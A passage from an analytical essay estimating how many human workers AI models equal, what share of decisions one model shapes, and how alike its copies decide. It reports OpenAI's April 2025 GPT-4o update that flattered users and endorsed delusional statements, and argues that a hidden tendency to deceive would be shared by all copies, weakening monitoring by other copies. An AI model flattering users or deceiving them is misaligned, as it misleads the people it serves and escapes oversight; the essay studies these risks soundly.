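| Agents on RE-Bench | 499,000 | 22 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, as Epoch AI counts them | 800,000 to 8 million | 1.4 to 14 million |
| 01.me's digital employee | 2.9 million | 3.9 million |
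| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks, from Ord's prices | 10 million | 1.1 million |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, from Ord's prices | 96 million | 0.1 million |

The count falls by a factor of about 2,000 from the top row to the bottom, though total tokens are the same in every row. No other input changes the count nearly as much as tokens per human workday. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same variable central to forecasts of electricity use. It suggests watching whether average use stays between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. Epoch AI's range of 800,000 to 8 million is at the lower end of that.

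The number also changes quickly. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of that drop comes from cheaper tokens and some from needing fewer of them, so the rate can't be applied directly to a token count. Still, a figure measured on GPT-5 in 2025 is probably too high for a 2026 model doing the same tasks.

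OpenAI has begun to estimate directly how long a person would take to do what users ask of Codex. *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had made a request that would take a person more than an hour, and 80.6% had made one that would take more than half an hour. These shares don't give the total hours of work, because a user needs only one such request to count. If OpenAI published that total, there would be no need to convert tokens.

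### Estimates for the whole world

Three estimates of the AI workforce are similar in size but differ in scope and date. Epoch AI estimated 7 million for OpenAI alone in late 2025, Milkweed estimated 8 million for roughly all the world's AI chips at the end of 2024, and 01.me estimated 6.8 million for the world in early 2026. If any one of them is right, the other two are probably far off.

Milkweed worked from prices. On METR's tasks, about $80 of model use matched 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so half an hour of H100 time equals one hour of expert work. With 4 million H100-equivalents, the world could supply 8 million hours of work every hour, compared with about 1 billion knowledge workers. The rental price drives this result. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would buy two hours of chip time and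 the estimate would drop to 2 million. (The price of model use also includes the developer's profit, which pushes the other way.)

Milkweed compared an hour of chip use with an hour of human work, but chips can run all week. If they did, they would match the hours of about 34 million full-time employees, or 3% of knowledge workers instead of 1%.

01.me counts 57.6 million tokens a month as one employee. That is a machine's speed, 100 tokens a second for 160 hours, or about twelve times the pace of human thought. One of 01.me's three methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of such an employee at different models' prices. The result depends heavily on whether customers buy expensive or cheap models.

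The newest estimate is much larger because it is a projection. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models. Li and Bye convert these into 140 to 700 million full-time employees, counting only hours worked. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion people. They also calculate that selling a fifth of the computing to customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue continued its recent fivefold growth, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so many of these agents may have no paying work to do.

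### Corrections for nights, failures and supervision

Epoch AI's token-based estimates already include night work, since they compare a full day of model output with a person's eight hours. Multiplying by three for round-the-clock running would count it twice. The estimates don't adjust for people taking weekends off, though. A person works about five days in seven, so the estimate of 7 million workers should be nearer 10 million.

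A copy writing 35 tokens a second is about four times as fast as a person thinking at 380 words a minute. Any method that counts tokens already includes this difference in speed, but Li and Bye's method counts hours, so a session equals 4.2 employees whether it writes 20 tokens a second or 200.

Failed attempts lower the number of human-equivalent workers. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, so a task of that length takes two attempts per success on average. If each attempt takes n tokens and succeeds with probability p, a success takes n ÷ p tokens on average. People also fail, and the hours METR assigns to a human task can include dead ends, so a fair comparison counts failed work on both sides.

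Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, and checking one attempt takes r hours. Each success then saves

h − r ÷ p

hours of human time. With half an hour of checking and a 50% success rate, a six-hour task saves five hours. A one-hour task saves nothing, although the model has done an hour of "human-equivalent" work. This assumes that the checker always spots a failure and that the agent can simply try again.

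The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that agents run for 3.14 workdays for every workday of an OpenAI researcher. He describes this as one engineer supervising three shifts of machine time. It comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one session running around the clock. Converted by thinking speed, each researcher would have gained 13 colleagues. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months still needed a person to step in, so the true gain is probably much smaller.

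Naam's doubts about dividing hard problems among agents also apply to worker counts. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could stall because it is hard to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

Every conversion in this section also applies only to tasks the model can do. If the target score is above what METR calls the model's plateau, no amount of spending reaches it, so there is no number of tokens per human hour. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and much of that time went to ideas that failed. METR let six models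 spend up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such improvements. The models started from an already highly tuned record and contributed little, but dividing their tokens by 240,000 would still have produced a number of workers.

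## What share of decisions one model makes or shapes

However many workers a model's output would match, its influence on who gets a job or a loan depends on whether anyone asks it and acts on the answer. Nobody counts decisions directly, so an estimate of a model's decision share has to combine things that researchers can measure separately:

decision share = u × f × m

Here u is the share of a domain's decisions for which people or programs use AI, f is the share of those decisions in which they follow its output, and m is the model's share of AI use in that domain.

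### The formula applied to programming

Programming has the most evidence. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which about 47% of developers used AI daily. If those developers used it for half of their coding choices and the others never used it, u is 23.5%. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, put Anthropic's models at around 60% of spending on programming in November 2025, so m is about 60%. If developers kept 60% of what the AI proposed, f is 60%. The product is 0.235 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 8.5%, so Anthropic's models would have made about one coding choice in twelve.

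The half and the value of f are invented. The result would be 2.8% if developers kept 20% of the proposals and 13.4% if they kept 95%.

Of the three factors, f is the least known. Surveys can measure AI use and services like OpenRouter can count traffic, but neither shows how often developers accept a line they were about to type anyway. Those suggestions don't count, and if they make up four out of five accepted suggestions, the 8.5% shrinks to 1.7%. The discount doesn't apply when a developer hands over a whole feature without considering the alternatives, because then the model makes the choices.

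Strictly, f should also be the rate at which people follow that particular model, because an average understates the influence of the models people follow most often. Suppose that developers follow Anthropic's models 80% of the time and all others 40% of the time, for an average of 64%. Using the average would give Anthropic's models a share of 9.0%, while the correct figure, using 80%, is 11.3%.

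Published figures for decision shares tend to be forecasts. In June 2025 the consultancy Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024. This prediction isn't evidence of the share in 2025 or now.

### How much people use AI to decide

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask a chatbot for. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A small version of GPT-5 sorted the messages, reading up to ten earlier ones for context, so no researcher saw the text. The researchers checked the model's sorting against people's judgements on a public set of chatbot conversations.

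In this sample, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% did neither. Of the messages about paid work, which made up 27% of the total in June 2025, 56% asked the model to produce something and 35% asked for information or advice. Over the year, the share of consumer messages asking for information or advice rose to 51.6% by late June 2025, while the share asking the model to produce something fell to 34.6%.

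The Asking category is a rough measure of decisions, because it includes questions about how to choose a health plan as well as who was president after Lincoln. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the messages using the US Department of Labor's list of work activities, and 8.5% fell under making decisions and solving problems. At 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, that works out to about 220 million a day, or a little over two a week for each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

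If an adult makes ten decisions a week that deserve some thought (an invented and probably low figure), ChatGPT's users would have brought it about a fifth of theirs. They were only about 10% of the world's adults, so u would have been about 2% across all adults. Some decisions take several messages, which lowers this estimate, while other chatbots and ChatGPT's growth since then raise it.

Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second among the work activities people used ChatGPT for in every occupation group with enough users to report more than one activity. Workers in computing occupations asked for advice in 47% of their work messages, compared with 32% for people in non-professional jobs. Chatterji and colleagues think ChatGPT's main economic value is in supporting decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive work.

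Surveys of working time suggest a smaller share. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from surveys of Americans that generative AI assisted between 1 and 5% of all working hours in late 2024. About 28% of American adults used ChatGPT at that time, so use was widespread but light. The estimate is two years old, and hours can understate influence, since someone may spend a minute asking a question and a week acting on the answer.

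None of these figures includes decisions that software makes without a person asking. The ChatGPT study left out OpenAI's business plans and all programs that call its models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that agents overtook people as a source of traffic on OpenRouter around the start of February 2026. An agent's request used about fifteen times as many tokens as a person's, so agents' lead in tokens was probably much larger than their lead in requests. For a company whose agents sort incoming job applications, u could be close to 1 even if none of its staff used a chatbot.

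### How often people follow the model

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has the most detailed figures on supervision. New users of Claude Code let every step run without approving it first in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic explains that people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch for problems.

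If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, they let 91% run to the end. The 91% is an upper limit on f, since a developer can still throw away the finished work. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches, and the person chose from a list Claude had drawn up.

Anthropic also looked at almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with human involvement was 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Complex tasks contain more choices, so people are probably involved in a smaller share of the model's decisions than of its tool calls. But Claude made these ratings itself, and Anthropic can't see whether customers review the results later.

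People who ask a chatbot for personal advice leave less evidence of what they did with it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such evidence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, focusing on those that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

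Their scale for actions comes close to measuring delegation. At the mild level, users ask for input but decide for themselves. At the moderate level, they regularly hand over significant single decisions, and at the severe level, many decisions in different areas of life. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message, repeating this over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

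Severe ratings for actions appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common severe problem, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe ratings of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

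Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message. They found signs of harm from actions in 0.018% of conversations and from false beliefs in 0.048%, which works out to about 270 and 720 conversations in the sample. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chat to say so.

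The low rates are not evidence that f is low, because the study measures how often delegation visibly goes wrong, which can be rare even if people follow a model most of the time. Someone who takes Claude's advice on a mortgage and is happy with the result doesn't count as harmed, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to advice is not harmful in itself. User ratings are little help in finding the bad cases. Conversations rated moderate or severe received more thumbs-up than average, so people seem to like answers that make a decision for them. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

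### How much of the use goes to one model

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so a market with an index of 2,000 is as concentrated as one with five equal-sized companies.

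Estimates of the index for AI range widely because they count different things:

- *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) covers the market for running language models.
- *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, uses providers' shares of activity on OpenRouter.
- *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business ties between companies and their model suppliers, whatever the amount of use.
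- Comscore's estimates cover the prompts that Americans send to AI assistants. The index for them is calculated here and depends slightly on how the five assistants other than ChatGPT and Gemini split the remaining 20%.

| What is measured | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models, early 2023 | 65% (OpenAI) | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Running language models, early 2026 | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 | 4.8 |
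| Americans' prompts to seven assistants, June 2026 | 50% (ChatGPT) | 3,480 to 3,800 | 2.6 to 2.9 |
| Providers on OpenRouter, 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Companies' ties to model suppliers, to June 2026 | not given | about 360 | 27.6 |

Consumer use is about three times as concentrated as developer use on OpenRouter, where developers can switch models by changing a line of code. Business ties to model suppliers look the least concentrated, but the top tenth of the 1,204 suppliers in that data have about 85% of the ties. So one model's share of the advice that ordinary people get is probably much higher than its share of automated work across the economy.

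OpenRouter's data are the most detailed but the least typical. In July 2026 it handled 58 trillion tokens a week, less than 2% of what all providers processed each week earlier in the year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) estimates that closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their volume almost tripled in those six months, which implies that everyone else's grew about fifteenfold. By July, Chinese models with published weights had about 66% of OpenRouter's activity.

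Shares of spending differ greatly from shares of tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites a mid-2025 study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, closed models took about 97% of the spending. If the price gap has held, the four American companies' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would still account for about 70% of spending, by the same calculation.

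Neither a model's share of tokens nor its share of spending measures its share of decisions. Token shares give too much weight to agents that reread long files, and to conversations that don't lead to any decision. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the tokens sent to open models went to role-play, where the choices have no consequence outside the story. Customers will probably pay for a better model where mistakes are serious, so spending seems a better guide than tokens for decisions about loans or diagnoses. For everyday advice, the number of requests is probably better than either.

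Market-wide averages can also hide how concentrated each use is. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure (2026)* reports that, in data up to April 2026, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models, and the median application sent all of its tokens to one model. If a firm builds software for screening job applicants on a single model and sells it to 5,000 employers, that model screens applicants for all 5,000, even if it has 5% of the world's AI traffic.

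"One model" also usually means several sets of weights, as with Google's Flash. ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, with smaller updates to the weights in between. About 60% of the Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled used one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same share held for programming, the 8.5% in the worked example would be about 5% for the leading version.

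Older versions also stay in use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes several versions of the same open model family receiving requests at the same time, probably because customers keep calling the version they built their software around. Whether it makes sense to count these versions as one model depends on how similar their choices are.

### Software and everything else

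The highest reported shares are for the AI companies' own code. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, and Google says AI wrote 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the tools they used.

Writing the code is only part of deciding what the software does. An engineer picks the feature, describes it, and accepts or rejects the result, while the model chooses the structure, the names and how to handle the awkward cases. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its own research at AL4, where a person only supervises. Research includes much more than code, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the share of code the model writes, but the gap suggests that a model can write most of the code while people still direct most of the tasks. The amount of direction is falling, though. Among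 Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

Software engineering made up almost half of the agent tool calls that Anthropic sampled, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Counting calls favours programming, because a coding agent may edit a file a hundred times in one task while a hiring agent can reject an applicant in a single call. Finance's share of the decisions that matter to someone could therefore be larger than its share of the calls.

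A figure of a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls doesn't measure what share of a country's loans involve Claude. That would require knowing how many applications lenders received and how many of them went through a language model. Lenders have used credit-scoring software for decades, so a bank that says it "uses AI in lending" may mean a statistical formula rather than a language model like Claude or GPT. Hiring has the same problem, since programs that filter CVs by keyword are much older than ChatGPT.

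A hypothetical insurance market shows what share a proper count might find. Suppose that insurers in one country handle 10 million claims a year, language models draft the decisions on 10% of them, staff approve 90% of the drafts, and one model writes 70% of the drafts. That model would have settled 630,000 claims, or 6.3%. If language models drafted every decision, its share would rise to 63%, even if its quality, its approval rate, and its position among rival models stayed the same. The share of decisions drafted by language models has the most room to grow in fields where adoption has barely started.

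Governments can directly set one model's share, m, by deciding which models their staff may use. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A ban reduces the model's share of that country's public administration to zero and divides its work among the remaining models.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that banks, health services, law firms and public bodies all need a supplier that can document how it handles data and accept legal liability. That requirement probably keeps AI out of many consequential decisions for now. It also leaves fewer acceptable suppliers, so once these institutions adopt AI, a few models could account for a larger share of their decisions than of the overall market.

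### Ten minds, or a slow spread

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project and an author of *AI 2027*, expects a handful of models to end up making nearly all important decisions. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described one to five companies each running a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, or "basically 10 minds" in total. In the formula, u and f are both close to 1, and m is about a tenth. His ranges allow for one to fifteen models, so an equal share for each would be between 7% and 100%.

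He was describing a future in which AI can replace people at nearly all work, including physical work done by robots, and whoever controls the AIs no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. His median date for AGI was 2029, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that progress would stall for a long time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that the models will keep improving but expect them to take decades to spread through consequential work, because organisations, laws and professional habits change slowly and mistakes there can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They expect people to keep control of such decisions,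 and they think much human work will consist of supervising AI.

The disagreement is mostly about u and f, and the evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better outside software. Agents make few irreversible decisions, a person is involved in most of what they do, and no field except programming accounts for more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. Kokotajlo's side can answer that the figures are early and that the trend within programming favours his view. Experienced users approve whole sessions in advance twice as often as new users do, and people seem to prefer advice that settles a question for them.

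Whether other fields will follow programming probably depends on how easily people can check the work. A developer can run a program to see if it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Nobody can test a hiring decision that way, because the rejected candidate never does the job. That could keep people in charge of hiring for longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it also makes a bad model harder to notice, and an employer that sees no failures may relax its supervision sooner than a software company would.

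People can also lose influence while they are still formally in charge. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces workers, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped using their own judgement, a model's preferences could shape a profession. A person would still sign every document, so a survey of who makes the final decision would show no change.

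Kokotajlo's figure of ten minds also depends on how many different models people use, and recent evidence on this is mixed. Companies outside the leading four have taken most of OpenRouter's traffic, which suggests a more varied future than he describes. But much of that growth is in models whose weights anyone can download. If fifty companies ran the same Chinese model under their own brand names, customers would seem to have fifty suppliers, but the decisions would all come from one set of weights.

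## How alike the copies of one model decide

If fifty companies run the same downloaded model under their own names, their services share its weights, but each company writes its own instructions, connects its own tools and serves its own customers. How similar the services' decisions are depends on how much the weights influence them compared with these other factors.

### Why one copy's flaw could be every copy's flaw

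Some AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2020 that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time will mostly be alike, largely because of cost. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running another copy of it, so a company with a new task will use a copy, perhaps with some extra training, instead of training a new one from scratch. Most organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train a rival model. A government that insists on its own system will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. When a company uses its current model to help build the next one, the new model may also pick up some of the old one's tendencies.

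If this is right, all copies share the same flaws. For example, if a model had a tendency to deceive its users that nobody noticed during training, nobody could rely on honest copies to expose the deceptive ones, because every copy would have it.

Critics reply that systems trained with the same method can still turn out differently, because companies train them further on different data. A bank might train a model on loan files while a games studio trains the same model on dialogue. Defenders answer that once a model is general enough, extra training mostly affects which task it does and not its underlying aims. Experiments on emergent misalignment count against that answer, because training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour in unrelated settings.

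Prompts, tools and documents don't change the weights, so they can't remove a flaw there. But such a flaw is a tendency to go wrong on certain inputs, and copies that never receive those inputs never show it. For example, if a model marks down job applicants who have a gap in their employment, all the copies that screen applicants will do so unless an employer's instructions prevent it. Copies that repair websites have the same flaw, but it doesn't affect their work.

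### Measuring likeness

The simplest test is to give one model the same prompt many times and compare the answers, which vary because the model generates words partly at random. This probably overstates how alike copies are in ordinary use, where no two receive exactly the same text.

Two answers can also match by luck, so researchers need to know how much agreement to expect by chance. Write a for the share of cases in which two copies agree, and c for the share in which they would agree by chance. Then

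agreement beyond chance = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This measure is 0 for two deciders whose choices are unrelated and 1 for two that always agree. In the earlier example of two equally good chairs, a was 52% and c was 50%, which gives 0.04, the same as ρ.

On factual questions, models agree mostly because they both answer correctly. Two models that each get 90% of questions right must agree on at least 80% of them. Researchers therefore measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

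### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models answering 12,032. Each Stanford question had three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offered ten answers, random picks would match 12.7% of the time, and the models matched 42.3% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is matching every time, these results are 0.40 for Stanford and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

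Each leaderboard has one answer per model for each question, so neither shows how often a model repeats its own mistakes. The nearest comparison in the data is between two closely related Llama models from Meta, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Having the same developer made little difference, adding about 2 percentage points to agreement on the Stanford questions and 7 on the Hugging Face ones. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy mattered more on the Stanford questions. When two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time (calculated from the published regression). The best models from rival companies therefore tend to share mistakes.

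Some of this agreement may come from the questions. People also fall for well-written wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally tempting. If an answer key is mistaken, two models can both answer correctly and still be counted as sharing an error. Giving the same questions to people would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

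Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a developer had no clear effect. The models' errors are probably less correlated than this, because any quirk in the human's rating affects both models' differences.

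They then simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When the employers' models varied at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model, 75% would get none, because the simulation gives them all the same ranking. Real employers would write different instructions, so their rankings would differ somewhat.

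Another version of the simulation covered hiring rather than interviews. Each employer hired one person and could move down its list until it filled the post, so about the same number of people found jobs whichever models the employers used. When employers relied on a single model, the best candidates were less likely to be hired, but people who received offers had a better choice of employer.

Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. A second copy of the same model is presumably the weakest check on mistakes that come from the weights.

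### Requests with no right answer

Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the answers in some other way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed, such as a request for a self-help page's motto, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers by how similar their embeddings were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

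Within one model, the average similarity score among the 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, from two different Chinese companies, at the top. Two Qwen models from the same company produced the same motto, word for word.

Answers to unrelated requests, which score 0.1, are a weak baseline for judging these scores. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and probably a length. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

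The likeness is smaller under this comparison, but between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, though Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that it does.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% chose a river. Two of these answers picked at random, usually from different models, would both be rivers about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so agreement on most of the others was probably lower.

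Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. If people also chose it 85% of the time, replacing them with models wouldn't change the overall share of river answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Choosing a product

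A shopping agent has to pick one product, so its choices are easy to compare. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made thousands of choices while the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each of these affected the choice.

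Copies of one model tended to favor the same product, but they did not all choose it. Among eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same Fitbit 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for each of the other two models. Copies varied even when one option was best. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time.

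Models from different developers shared some biases, but the strength of those biases varied. All three preferred the top row, avoided products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those labelled "Overall Pick". If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the "Overall Pick" label raised that to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. But GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right.

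The table shows how often two copies would pick the same item from a page of eight identical products, calculated from Allouah and colleagues' estimates of these position effects. If both copies chose at random, they would match 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Favourite position | Share of copies choosing it | How often two copies agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | 20.7% | 0.09 |
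| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | 17.9% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | 14.1% | 0.02 |

Two GPT-4.1 shopping agents would choose different products about four times out of five. But among a million such agents, about 374,000 would choose the product in the top left corner, three times as many as if the choices were spread evenly across the products. A copy of one model and a copy of another would agree between 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, barely more than chance.

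The agents' preference for the top left corner of the page helps one seller only if they all see the same page. If the shop shuffles the order for each visitor, the agents still favour that corner, but a different product is there each time and no seller gains. Copies that share a preference therefore reach the same outcome only when they face similar situations.

Successive versions of a model can also have opposite preferences. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and the products' market shares changed substantially. A seller whose product was in the bottom row would have lost sales without changing anything.

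### What instructions change

A company that knows about a bias can tell its copies to avoid it. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, but this did little to reduce their preference for certain positions. The preference also remained when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of a web page. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made them much more sensitive to price and less attentive to the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained.

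To test instructions on creative work, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways. In one version, they asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. In another, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In a third, they asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. They ran each version 50 times on each of the twelve topics with each of 15 models. Including the original wording, that makes 54,000 answers (6 × 12 × 15 × 50).

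Every rewording increased variety on most measures, and the poet persona increased it most. One measure is roughly the number of separate directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. With the persona, it rose from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all 15 models pooled. The variety of ideas changed less than the variety of wording. On a typical topic, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, which were designed to prevent such overlap. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance.

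In each of these tests, every copy received the same new instruction. Real deployers write different instructions, which should make the copies' decisions differ more, though the tests don't measure by how much.

### One update across hundreds of millions of conversations

Laboratory tests keep the prompts fixed and sample the model repeatedly. In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran nearly the reverse test when it changed a model's weights while users were having very different conversations with it.

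OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

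The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The tests before release didn't catch the model's flattery. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

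This is good evidence that a tendency in the weights can show up across very different contexts, although OpenAI hasn't published how many answers it affected. The repair was also quick because the copies shared one model. OpenAI reduced much of the harm with a single new system prompt, then replaced the faulty weights with an older set.

If a model tends to flatter, all its copies share that bias, but they may give different people opposite advice. A person who wants to leave a job may be told to go, while one who wants to stay is told that staying is wise. Before an election, such a model might strengthen everyone's existing opinions without favouring a candidate. On some questions, however, it would push everyone the same way. If it encourages people to act on impulse, more of them will resign, spend money or send angry messages.

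### Seven hundred agents out of 1,200

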